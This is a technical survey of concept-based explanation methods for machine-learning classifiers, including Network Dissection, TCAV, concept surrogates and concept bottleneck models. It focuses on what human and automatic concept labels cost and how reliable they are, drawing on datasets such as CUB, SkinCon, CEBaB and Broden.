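# Human-labelled concepts and automatically inferred features in model explanation: cost and reliability

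## Where concept labels enter an explanation

Concept-based explanation methods describe a machine-learning model's behaviour through concepts, which are features a person can name and recognise, such as "striped", "has a stove" or "written in the passive voice". For example, an explanation might be that a photograph classifier gives higher kitchen scores to pictures with a stove. Checking this requires knowing which pictures have a stove, and the classifier does not provide that information. It comes from concept labels, each of which records whether a given input has a given concept. The labeller is whatever assigns these labels (a person, an object detector or another neural network), and the explained model is the model under examination.

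Human labels take time and money. Automatic labels are cheap but have errors of their own. How much this matters depends on how a method uses its labels. Some methods need an outline around every instance of a concept, such as a stove, while others need only a few dozen example pictures.

### Pixels, words and concepts

An image classifier takes in pixel values, so the obvious way to explain it is in terms of pixels. A saliency map gives, for one picture and one class, the rate at which the class score changes as each pixel changes. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, object that such a map covers a single picture, so anyone interested in the whole class must look through many maps and form an impression. If the ears are bright on the map of one cat and dim on another, it is unclear how much ears matter to "cat". The user also cannot choose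 which concept a map addresses. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives examples of what people want to know instead, such as whether "glass" or "paper" mattered to a prediction and which mattered more.

Kim and colleagues also tested how well people read the saliency maps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the images, some of them wrong. They then measured accuracy on pictures without captions to estimate whether each network relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty crowd workers judged the same thing from the maps. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. The experiment was small and used only two kinds of map, but a result so close to chance still matters.

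Words carry more meaning than pixels, and the case for concept labels in text rests more on how language works than on experiment. "Was" occurs in both "the soup was cold" and "the soup was eaten", but only the second is passive, so a weight on "was" cannot express a preference for passive sentences. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers, uses "overpriced" and "favourite" as concepts for judging the sentiment of a restaurant review. A reviewer can complain about prices without writing "overpriced". A concept groups many wordings or pixel patterns under one name and keeps the same meaning across inputs. Labels are necessary because the inputs do not come grouped this way.

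In an invented example, a classifier scores 10,000 photographs as "kitchen" on a scale from 0 to 1. A stove appears in 500 of them (5%) and truly raises the score by 0.40. Photographs with and without stoves are otherwise alike on average, so comparing their scores should give a difference of 0.40 if the labels are right. A frequency of 5% is ordinary. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found dogs in 12.0% of the images in one common labelled collection, Pascal, and in 0.5% of another, ADE20k.

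### Matching units to concepts

A convolutional network, the standard image classifier of the 2010s, consists of layers of units. Each unit responds to an image with an activation map, a coarse grid of numbers that gives the strength of its response at each location. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a procedure for naming these units. The procedure needs a probe dataset, which is a set of labelled inputs used to examine the model being explained. The paper used Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, most of them with masks that mark which pixels belong to an instance of the concept, such as a stove or a chair.

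The procedure runs the explained model on every image and collects the maps of unit $k$. Over all places in all images, it finds the threshold that only the top 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed. It then enlarges each map to the size of the concept mask and keeps the region above the threshold, $M_k(x)$. The last step compares this region with the mask $L_c(x)$ of each concept $c$ by intersection over union (IoU):

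$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The bars denote pixel counts, and the sums run over all images that have labels of the relevant category. If a unit's regions cover 60,000 pixels, the stove masks cover 40,000, and the two share 10,000, then the union is 90,000 and the IoU is 0.11. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept when the IoU exceeds 0.04, and if several concepts pass, they keep the one with the highest IoU. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass it once they share about 8% of their area. Other thresholds changed the number of detectors they counted but left the ranking of networks stable.

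The 0.5% threshold is strict because looser thresholds tie units to generic concepts. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) varied the threshold in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, looser settings labelled both a unit selective for horses and another selective for paintings as "brown". A stricter threshold missed some objects.

Individual units match human concepts better than arbitrary mixtures of units do. When Bau and colleagues randomly mixed the 256 units of one layer, in a way that preserved the network's ability to classify, the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. But crowd workers accepted only 71% of the concept names given to units in the last convolutional layer as descriptive, compared with 91% of descriptions written by people.

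The method can find only concepts that the masks cover. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to the corner of a room, for which Broden has no label. The names also depend heavily on the probe dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues named 123 units once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, and 60 of them received very different names. One was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

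Explaining an output with named units also requires knowing how much each unit contributed to it. Zhou and colleagues multiply each unit's activation by its weight in the classifier's score and list the largest products. For one photograph that a classifier labelled "gardening", the top units were detectors for person, arm, plate and potted plant.

### Concept activation vectors

A network may represent a concept across many units, none of which matches it well alone. A concept activation vector is a direction in the model's internal activations that separates inputs with the concept from inputs without it. To find one for "stove", an analyst collects photographs with stoves and a set of random photographs, runs the model being explained on both, and records the activations $f_l(x)$ at some layer $l$. The analyst then trains a linear classifier on these activations to separate the two sets.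 The vector $v_C^l$ for concept $C$ is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the stove side.

Labels here apply to whole pictures, so nobody has to draw masks, and a few labelled pictures can be enough. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from a search engine and found that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. The random photographs serve as examples without the concept, but nobody checks them, so some may show it. In the kitchen example, about 5% of them would contain a stove.

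Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), the method of Kim and colleagues, measures whether a small step along the vector raises the score of a class. Write $h_{l,k}$ for the part of the network that turns activations at layer $l$ into the raw score for class $k$. The sensitivity of that score to the concept, for input $x$, is the directional derivative

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

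and the TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which it is positive. If class $k$ has $n_k$ inputs and the derivative is positive for $n_k^{+}$ of them, then

$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{n_k^{+}}{n_k}$$

If the derivative is positive for 800 of 1,000 kitchen photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. The score depends only on the derivative's sign, so a concept that always raised the kitchen score, even very slightly, would get a TCAV score of 1. TCAV therefore cannot return the 0.40 in the example. It can only indicate how consistently a step towards "stove" raises the kitchen score.

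Even a random set of pictures yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fit, typically 500 times, with fresh random photographs, and keep a concept only if a statistical test shows that its TCAV scores differ from 0.5. The test removed a spurious "dotted" concept for zebras, and in the caption experiment the scores closely followed the known answer. The test offers less protection against bad concept labels, because a concept set with the same mistake in every run can still produce a stable vector.

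The stability of a concept vector within one dataset does not carry over to another. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted vectors for 32 concepts on both ADE20k and Pascal. The classifiers worked reasonably well, ranking a picture with the concept above one without it more than 85% of the time on average. Yet the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

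### Surrogates fitted on concepts

A surrogate is a simple model, such as a linear model or a decision tree, that someone fits to predict the explained model's output from concepts. The internal activations play no part in the basic version, which needs only labels and outputs. For the kitchen classifier a linear surrogate has the form

$$\text{score}(x) \approx \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{stove}} \cdot \text{stove}(x) + \dots$$

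where stove$(x)$ is 1 if the label marks a stove and 0 otherwise. With correct labels the fitted $\beta_{\text{stove}}$ is 0.40, up to sampling error, and that number is the explanation. Everything the surrogate has to go on is in the labels.

The usual measure of a surrogate is fidelity, which *Concept Tree* (2019) defines as the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the explained model make the same prediction. In *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured it for a scene classifier, using 112 concepts from ADE20k and a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. When the classifier only had to tell indoor from outdoor scenes, six concepts (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) reproduced 95.7% of its outputs. With 16 scene categories, fidelity fell to 46.2%. A linear model fitted on the classifier's own internal features reached 78.0% on the same images, so the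 vocabulary (the list of concepts an explanation may use) missed much of what drove the outputs. The surrogate recovered 99.0% of the "home or hotel" predictions but none for seven other categories, perhaps partly because ADE20k has so many pictures of homes.

The coefficients are correlations, and some look odd. In *Overlooked Factors*, Ramaswamy and colleagues show an explanation of "bedroom" with 37 concepts, in which a bed adds 4.2 to the score, a coffee table subtracts 1.5 and the sky adds 1.3. Their explanation of "hockey arena" used grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal.

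Even correct labels can lead to a wrong explanation, because they describe what is in the picture, which may differ from what the network detected. The same study found that many concepts are harder for a network to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. For example, toilet, shower and bathtub were all harder to learn than "bathroom". A network that recognises bathrooms more easily than bathtubs may well not be using bathtubs to do it. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) reviews one response, which is to attach concept predictors to the explained model's own layers and use their outputs as the surrogate's inputs. In *SurroCBM* (2023), the surrogate learns its own concepts and maps them to the output through a decision tree. This removes the need for labels, but someone still has to work out what each concept means.

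### Concept bottleneck models and their correction

Network Dissection, TCAV and surrogates all describe a model that already exists. A concept bottleneck model has concepts in its design: it predicts the concepts first and computes its answer from them alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write $g$ for the part that turns an input into concept scores and $f$ for the part that turns those scores into an answer. Each training example $x_i$ carries both the right answer $y_i$ and a label $c_{ij}$ for every concept $j$. Training uses two losses. The task loss $L_Y$ penalises wrong answers and the concept loss $L_C$ penalises departures from the concept labels:

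$$\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big( L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big) \Big)$$

In joint training, $\lambda$ sets how much the concept labels count. When $\lambda$ is near zero, the result is an ordinary network whose middle layer need not mean anything. Koh and colleagues compare joint training with two alternatives. In sequential training, $g$ first learns from the concept labels, and $f$ then learns from the predictions of $g$. In independent training, $f$ learns from the true concept labels and receives predicted concepts only when the model is in use. All three methods require concept labels only for training.

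The bottleneck need not reduce accuracy much. On knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, the joint model had a typical error of 0.418 on a severity scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts, it misclassified 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* argues, however, that some later designs bypass the concept layer entirely.

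The architecture also lets a user correct a concept. Suppose the kitchen classifier is a bottleneck model that has overlooked a stove. The user sets "stove" to 1, $f$ recomputes the answer, and the kitchen score rises by 0.40. In the x-ray task, replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with their recorded values cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. A program, rather than a radiologist, made these corrections by looking up the values in the dataset, most of which came from a single radiologist's reading. Koh and colleagues call the equivalent bird results optimistic because the experiment assumes a user who never misidentifies a concept.

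Correcting concept scores to their true values can also make a model's answers worse. This happened, though only slightly, in the x-ray task when Koh and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 and the scores drifted away from the concepts. The independent model did best when the true values replaced all ten concepts, as expected, since its $f$ had learned from true values. Five years later, *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) still noted the lack of a principled approach to such corrections. A correction also changes only a value inside the model, so changing "swelling" can change the predicted grade even if swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it.

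### Who writes, who labels, and when the name arrives

Calling a concept "human" or "automatic" can leave unclear which part of the work a human did. Knab and colleagues separate the semantics of concepts (which ones to use and what they mean) from their grounding (how to detect them in data), and criticize earlier work for leaving this distinction implicit. Researchers can also choose which of the two to establish first.

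Writing the list of concepts takes little work. The bird dataset has 112, and in a survey of crowd workers by Ramaswamy and colleagues, most wanted no more than 32 in an explanation. Labelling takes more work as the dataset grows, and applying the 112 concepts to all 11,788 bird photographs requires about 1.3 million labels. A team can therefore have experts choose every concept, such as "stove", but leave the decision about which images show it to a vision-language model, a model trained on images and text that can judge whether a description fits an image.

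A method can start with a name and search for the matching feature, or find a recurring pattern and name it later. This order is a separate choice from who writes the vocabulary. Network Dissection, for example, uses a word list that exists beforehand, but the units form during training without reference to that list and are named at the end.

| Method | Who writes the vocabulary | Who labels the inputs | Which comes first |
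|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Makers of the probe dataset | People, except for colours | Feature |
| TCAV | The analyst | The analyst, by choosing example pictures | Name |
| Surrogate in *ELUDE* | Makers of the probe dataset | People | Name |
| *SurroCBM* | Nobody in advance | The surrogate itself | Feature |
| Bottleneck model for knee x-rays | Clinicians | Radiologists | Name |
| Many recent bottleneck models | A language model | A vision-language model | Name |

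The likely errors depend on whether the name or the feature comes first. If people start with a name such as "stove", its intended meaning is clear, but the labeller may miss stoves or mark ovens as stoves. A feature that is found first and named later reflects a pattern that exists in the data or the model, but the name may fit it badly. For example, a feature named "stove" might respond to any shiny metal surface.

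## What human concept labels cost and how reliable they are

Four numbers determine what it costs to label a dataset by hand:

$$\text{cost} = N \times K \times A \times p$$

$N$ is the number of inputs, $K$ the number of concepts, $A$ the number of annotators who judge each input, and $p$ the price of one judgement. In the kitchen example, one annotator checks all 10,000 photographs for stoves, so $N = 10{,}000$ and $K = A = 1$. At half a cent per judgement, this costs 50 dollars. But explanations usually use more than one concept, and with one annotator per photograph, nobody can tell which labels are mistakes.

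### The price of labelling birds

Koh and colleagues used bird photographs from CUB, a collection of 11,788 pictures of 200 species. Crowd workers described each picture with 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as a red belly. With one annotator per picture, that makes about 3.7 million judgements (11,788 × 312). In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues reduced this to about 330,000 questions by sorting the attributes into 28 groups and asking one question per group. A single question about belly colour, for example, settled 15 attributes.

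Wah and colleagues give no price, but other studies do. In *Human-Machine CRFs for Identifying Bottlenecks in Holistic Scene Understanding* (2014), Mottaghi, Fidler and colleagues replaced parts of a scene-recognition system with crowd workers and paid them 3 to 5 cents for 20 questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues paid participants in their survey 12 dollars an hour, and the participants took a median of 46.2 seconds to check one picture for 32 concepts. That comes to 1.4 seconds and about 0.48 cents per judgement. Both figures are slightly too high because the participants also used the time to guess a model's output.

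| Basis of the estimate for CUB | Units of work | Price per unit | One annotator | Five annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped questions, 2014 rate | 330,064 | 0.15–0.25 cents | 500–830 dollars | 2,500–4,100 dollars |
| Separate judgements, 2014 rate | 3,677,856 | 0.15–0.25 cents | 5,500–9,200 dollars | 27,600–46,000 dollars |
| Separate judgements, 12 dollars an hour | 3,677,856 | 0.48 cents | 17,700 dollars | 88,500 dollars |

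The lowest estimate is probably too low, since choosing among 15 colours takes longer than answering yes or no. All the estimates cover only payments to workers, not the time researchers spend designing the task and checking the answers. Even so, grouping the attributes into questions saves more than a change in wages is likely to.

Text takes longer to judge. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) collected restaurant reviews and had workers label the food, service, ambiance and noise in each as positive, negative or unknown. They paid 35 cents per batch of ten examples, which is 3.5 cents per label if an example covers one concept and 0.9 cents if it covers all four. Five workers labelled each text, so a finished label cost between 4 and 18 cents.

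### New concepts, new domains and experts

Adding a concept to CUB requires annotators to label all 11,788 photographs for it. At 0.48 cents per judgement, this costs 57 dollars with one annotator per photograph and 284 with five, so money is hardly an obstacle. Labelling a new domain is much harder, because neither the vocabulary nor the existing labels carry over, and crowd workers may not be able to recognise the new concepts.

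Earlier dermatology datasets with concept labels were small and covered only melanoma. One had 200 pictures and another 1,011, each with seven clinical attributes. Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) designed the labels in *SkinCon* to be useful for many diseases. Two dermatologists first chose 48 concepts, such as "plaque", "scale" and "ulcer", from the terms dermatologists use to describe skin to one another. A single dermatologist with six years of experience then labelled 3,230 pictures from one collection and 656 from another. That amounts to 186,528 judgements, about a twentieth of the number in CUB.

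The paper reports no price. If a dermatologist took one minute per picture and cost 150 dollars an hour, the 3,886 pictures would take about 65 hours and cost about 9,700 dollars, or 2.50 dollars each. A crowd worker at the 0.48-cent rate would cost 23 cents per picture. The dermatologist's time and hourly rate are invented, but the difference indicates why expert datasets tend to be small and to have one annotator per picture.

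Most of the money in such a project pays for confirming that a concept is absent. In a sample of 323 pictures, the dermatologist marked 1,082 concepts as present, an average of 3.3 out of 48 per picture. Redness of the skin (erythema) appeared in 2,139 pictures of the larger collection, while several concepts appeared in only five. Daneshjou and colleagues used only the 22 concepts that appeared in at least 50 of the collection's pictures in their own experiments, so the expert time spent labelling the other 26 did not contribute to their results.

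Medical studies also save money by leaving concepts unassessed. For the knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues used, radiologists assessed most of the concepts only in patients who had arthritis in at least one knee at some visit. The researchers assumed the concepts were absent in everyone else and set the values to zero, so a mild bone spur in one of those patients would count as absent. Two radiologists read each x-ray for the overall grade and the narrowing of the joint space, with a third reader for certain disagreements. Only one radiologist read it for the remaining concepts. Koh and colleagues then dropped eight of the 18 concepts because at least 95% of the training x-rays lacked them.

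### Broden and its machine-made labels

Most projects avoid these costs by reusing labels that someone else has paid for. Broden, the probe dataset of Network Dissection, merges five earlier collections into 63,305 images with 1,197 concepts. Zhou and colleagues combined synonyms under one English word and ignored positions such as "left" and "top", so a region labelled "left front cat leg" in one source becomes both "cat" and "leg". They also blocked 29 overly general synonyms, such as "machine" for a car, and kept only concepts with at least ten examples.

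| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | People |
| Object | 584 | 491 | People |
| Part | 234 | 854 | People |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | People |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | People |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | A program |

The rows add up to 1,376 concepts, presumably because some words belong to more than one category. The averages obscure how little data some concepts have. If a unit responds to half of 38 images of a scene, the estimated response rate has a 95% margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way.

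A program labelled the colours by assigning one of eleven colour names to every pixel. Multiplying the number of concepts by the average number of images per concept gives about 1.2 million pairs of an image and a concept it contains, and colours account for 54% of them. So a dataset that researchers treat as human-labelled gets more than half of its image-level labels from a machine. Using a program for colours is sensible because a pixel's colour follows fairly directly from its value, whereas no simple rule identifies objects such as stoves.

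### One label for a whole species

CUB's raw labels are noisy. Koh and colleagues point out that each label came from one crowd worker with no expertise in birds, and that some attributes are nearly the same. One worker might call a belly red and another rufous, a reddish brown. The dataset records some of this uncertainty by including the worker's own certainty rating and the seconds spent on each attribute label, according to the copy of *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* on GitHub.

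Koh and colleagues dealt with the noise by taking a vote within each species. If $a_{ij}$ is the worker's label for attribute $j$ on photograph $i$, and species $s$ has $n_s$ photographs, every photograph of that species receives the label

$$c_{sj} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i \in s} a_{ij} > \frac{1}{2} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They then kept the attributes that were present in at least ten species after the vote, which left 112 of the 312.

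The majority vote removes random mistakes very well. Most species have about 60 photographs, and if each worker is independently right 80% of the time, a majority of 60 is almost never wrong. The vote doesn't reliably remove confusions that many workers share. If 45% of the workers call a belly red, 40% rufous and 15% brown, no colour has a majority, and the species is left without a belly colour.

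The vote also changes the meaning of a label such as "black wings", which now describes the typical bird of the species rather than the bird in the photograph. A photograph keeps the label even if a branch hides the wings, or if it shows a young bird or a female whose wings are brown. Koh and colleagues acknowledge these exceptions and consider the approximation mostly true for CUB. However, these labels reward a model for inferring wing colour from the species, so a network that recognises a crow by its beak can score perfectly on "black wings" without detecting a wing.

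The 112 attributes on 11,788 photographs amount to 1.3 million labels, but they contain only 200 × 112 = 22,400 separate values, because every photograph of a species has the same labels. The labels therefore cannot help to explain why a classifier recognised one crow and missed another of the same species. Hidden attributes kept their species label in training, but when Koh and colleagues simulated a user who corrects the model's concepts, they set every attribute that was not visible to zero. The same hidden wing could therefore be labelled black in training and not black in the correction.

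### How often annotators disagree

Five people labelled each text in CEBaB, so their disagreement can be measured directly. Abraham and colleagues accept a label when at least three of the five chose it. Of the 46,653 combinations of a text and a concept, only 667, or 1.4%, had no majority. The share was 0.8% for noise and 1.9% for ambiance. Five people choosing at random among three options would fail to reach a majority 37% of the time, so the workers shared an understanding of the concepts. The researchers had selected these workers for doing well on earlier tasks.

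A concept can get a majority label even when workers disagree considerably about it. For "The food was average, but the service was terrible", three workers labelled the food negative, one positive and one unknown, so the final label is "negative". Workers found it harder to agree on overall ratings than on single concepts, and 12% of the texts had no majority on the five-star scale. If any version of a review lacked a majority, Abraham and colleagues put all its versions in the training set. This keeps ambiguous cases out of the test set, so test scores describe performance only on reviews that people found fairly clear.

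Agreement among experts is harder to interpret. In SkinCon, a second dermatologist checked 323 pictures and accepted 97.6% of the labelled concepts. This dermatologist saw the existing labels and judged only those, so the check could not reveal concepts that the first dermatologist had missed. In a stricter test, two other dermatologists labelled 956 pictures from scratch, and Daneshjou and colleagues report 94% agreement with the original labels.

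That figure means little if it counts absent concepts, as it may. With 3.3 marks per picture out of 48, an annotator who marked nothing at all would agree 93% of the time. Cohen's kappa is a standard correction for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect if both annotators placed their usual number of marks at random. If both dermatologists mark 3.3 concepts per picture, $p_e$ is 0.87 and $\kappa$ is about 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They would then agree on only about 1.9 of the 3.3 concepts that each of them marks. If the 94% refers only to marked concepts, agreement is far better.

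Some disagreement arises because labellers have to judge size from a photograph, which Daneshjou and colleagues note is subjective. For example, macules and patches are both flat marks on the skin, but a macule is smaller than one centimetre and a patch is larger.

Mottaghi and colleagues measured how annotators' accuracy depends on the information they are shown. Crowd workers named segments of photographs, such as a piece of sky or cow. They were right 99.2% of the time when they could see the surrounding part of the picture, 79.0% when they saw only the segment, and 75.6% when the segment's size and position were also hidden. In the main study, the researchers showed segments alone, typically to ten people each, and the most popular answer was right 72.2% of the time. An automatic classifier that could use the surroundings reached 77.4%. Paying for more annotators raises $A$ in the cost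 formula but doesn't give them information missing from the input.

People also agree less about simple visual patterns than about objects. The 91% of human-written unit descriptions that crowd workers accepted, mentioned earlier, were for the last convolutional layer, where many units respond to objects. Zhou and colleagues found that workers accepted 76% in the second layer, where colours and textures are more common.

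### The probe dataset, learnability and human limits

An explanation may be unstable even when the labels are accurate. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier using two human-labelled datasets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), and found that switching between them changed the unit names, concept vectors and surrogate models.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is how often each concept occurs and what it occurs with. They also considered whether a renamed unit responds to both concepts and each dataset reveals only one, but the concept from the other dataset usually scored below the 0.04 threshold. The concept vectors are somewhat weaker evidence, because many different directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions can separate the same two sets of pictures. The cosine similarity was 0.267 for "ceiling" and −0.024 for "rock".

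They recommend choosing a probe dataset that resembles the explained model's training data, but concede that there are few labelled datasets to choose from. For most models, following this advice would mean paying for new labels.

Many concepts are also harder for a network to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear models to predict each concept from the features of a standard image network. They scored these models by normalised average precision, which measures how well a model ranks images that show the concept above those that don't, adjusted for how common the concept is. The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scenes they are meant to explain. For CUB, the medians were 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species.

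In each of the ten scene classes that the researchers examined, at least one of the five concepts with the most weight in the explanation was harder to learn than the scene. For kitchens, all five were. The class scored 33.9%, and the concepts scored lower: work surface 24.8%, stove 18.2%, cabinet 10.3%, refrigerator 8.8% and door frame 2.8%. The researchers conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn. However, labelling errors and small numbers of examples would also lower these scores, and the experiment does not separate them from genuine difficulty, so a concept that looks unlearnable may just have poor labels.

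In the same study, 125 crowd workers each looked at ten pictures. Three groups, given 8, 16 and 32 concepts respectively, marked which ones were present in each picture, then guessed which of four classes the model had chosen. A fourth group saw example pictures for each class instead of concepts.

| What participants saw | Share of present concepts they found | Median time per picture | Model's class recovered |
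|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

The second column is the participants' sensitivity, the share of inputs with a concept that a labeller marks. With 32 concepts to check, participants missed over four in ten of those recorded as present in the reference labels, which are existing human labels and can also be wrong. At that rate, a worker would find only 284 of the 500 stoves in the kitchen example. The estimate of 0.48 cents per judgement is for judgements of this quality. Asking about fewer concepts at a time improves the judgements, but with eight concepts per picture, each one takes 2.2 seconds and costs about 0.73 cents.

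For the groups with concepts, the last column shows the result of applying the explanation to the concepts each participant marked. The researchers had selected pictures for which the explanation gave the model's class when it used the reference labels, so marks that matched those labels would have recovered the class every time. The participants' marks did so less than two thirds of the time. The results varied widely between people, and the small advantage over example pictures may be noise.

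The preference for at most 32 concepts came from a question about trading simplicity against accuracy. 82% of the participants chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. This limit reflects what people want to read, and developers looking for a fault in a model might accept more. The limit would still reduce the cost of labelling if a team knew beforehand which 32 concepts it needed, but teams usually find out by labelling many more and discarding the rest.

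### What a small example set saves

Much of this expense seems avoidable with concept activation vectors, for which Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept. Daneshjou and colleagues tested how many examples skin concepts need by fitting classifiers on sets of different sizes, and accuracy levelled off at around 50 examples with the concept and 50 without. Labelling 100 pictures for each of CUB's 312 attributes would take 31,200 judgements. At 0.48 cents each, these would cost $150, compared with $17,700 for labelling every picture.

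This saves time when examples are easy to find. A search engine returns 50 pictures of stoves in seconds, and a person can quickly remove the mistakes. Examples of rare or specialised concepts can take much longer to find. "Burrow", the track that a mite leaves in the skin, appeared in five of SkinCon's 3,230 pictures from the larger collection. At that frequency, a dermatologist would have to go through about 32,000 random pictures to find 50 examples.

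A small labelled set also leaves the rest of the data unlabelled. Network Dissection and surrogates require concept labels for every input, so 50 good examples help only if a classifier trained on them labels the remaining pictures, which introduces its own errors. A larger set does not make a vector independent of its source either, since the vectors from ADE20k and Pascal differed even though each dataset had thousands of labelled pictures.

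Checking an explanation can require far more human work than producing it. For CEBaB, crowd workers rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing one concept at a time and keeping everything else the same, for example by turning praise for the lobster into a complaint. The originals and rewrites together came to 15,089 texts. Each rewrite cost 25 cents, for a total of about 3,200 dollars before labelling. Abraham and colleagues could then run a sentiment classifier on both versions of a review and compare the actual change in its output with the change that an explanation method predicted.

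An adapted form of TCAV did worse in this test than a very simple baseline, which finds another real review with the desired combination of concepts and takes the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two reviews. The baseline needs concept labels for the reviews it compares, and another trained classifier supplied them. TCAV used no labels at that stage. Access to labels probably helped the baseline, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because another method without them matched the baseline on the direction of the effects.

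## Object detectors and segmentation networks as labellers

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in a picture, and a segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel. Either can cheaply replace human annotators for concepts that have a location in the picture, such as "stove". *SAM 3*, by Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), presents a segmentation model from Meta that takes 30 milliseconds per picture on one graphics processor. At that speed, checking each of CUB's 11,788 photographs separately for each of 312 attributes would take about 31 hours. At an assumed price of four dollars an hour for the processor, this would cost about 120 dollars, compared with 17,700 dollars for crowd workers.

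### From boxes to concept labels

The network takes in a photograph and returns candidate boxes or masks, each with a class name and a confidence score. The analyst sets a threshold $T$ and discards the candidates below it. If at least one stove candidate remains, the photograph gets the label "stove":

$$\text{stove}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \max_j s_j(x) > T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

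Here $s_j(x)$ is the score of the $j$-th stove candidate in photograph $x$. Methods that need outlines, such as Network Dissection, keep the masks themselves. Segmentation networks with a fixed list of classes often use no threshold and give each pixel the class with the highest score.

One wrongly accepted candidate is enough to produce a false label. If a network evaluates 100 candidates per photograph, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of being mistaken for a stove, about 10% of the photographs without a stove will be labelled as having one.

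Lowering the detection threshold reduces missed stoves but increases false detections. Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.5 finds 400 of the 500 stoves in the kitchen example and wrongly marks 190 of the 9,500 other photographs. About 68% of the marked photographs then contain a stove. If lowering the threshold to 0.15 raises these counts to 480 and 950, the detector misses only 20 stoves, but only 34% of the marked photographs contain one. When a concept is rare, false detections can outnumber true ones even if the false detection rate is low.

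### Machine-made masks for Network Dissection

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) replaced the human-labelled masks of Network Dissection with the output of a segmentation network. They could then use 36,500 photographs from Places365, which has only scene labels. They could also label images generated by another network, which nobody could have annotated in advance.

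Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2018) presented the segmentation network in *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding*. They trained it on a version of Broden in which they had merged similar concepts and removed rare ones, leaving 335 object classes. Bau and colleagues split the box around each object into top, bottom, left and right halves and treated these as additional parts. If they did this for all 335 classes, this geometric rule produced 1,340 of the 1,452 parts in their vocabulary.

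The model being explained was a scene classifier. A unit's active region was wherever its activation was in the top 1%, and a match again required an IoU of at least 0.04. The 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Units two layers earlier matched fewer object classes (28) but more parts (25). One unit in the last layer matched "airplane" with an IoU of 0.09, although the classifier was trained only on scene labels such as "runway" and "hangar".

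### The limit on measured IoU

The segmentation network is a poor substitute for human masks on many concepts. When Xiao and colleagues compared its output with human annotations, the mean IoU was 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. The network gave 77.1% of object pixels the right class, but large and common classes such as "wall" and "sky" dominate pixel accuracy, whereas mean IoU counts every class equally. None of these figures comes from Places365, whose photographs have no human object masks to compare with.

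These errors limit the score of a unit that detects a concept perfectly. Write $T_c$ for the pixels that truly show concept $c$, $L_c$ for the labeller's mask and $M_k$ for the active region of unit $k$. For a perfect unit, $M_k = T_c$, so

$$\mathrm{IoU}(M_k, L_c) = \mathrm{IoU}(T_c, L_c)$$

The right-hand side is the labeller's score against the truth. Suppose stoves cover 40,000 pixels, the labeller's masks cover 30,000, and the two share 13,300. Their union is 56,700 pixels, so the labeller's IoU is 0.23. A unit that is active on exactly the stove pixels therefore also scores 0.23 against the labeller's masks. A unit can score higher only if it shares some of the labeller's mistakes, and one that shared all of them would score 1.

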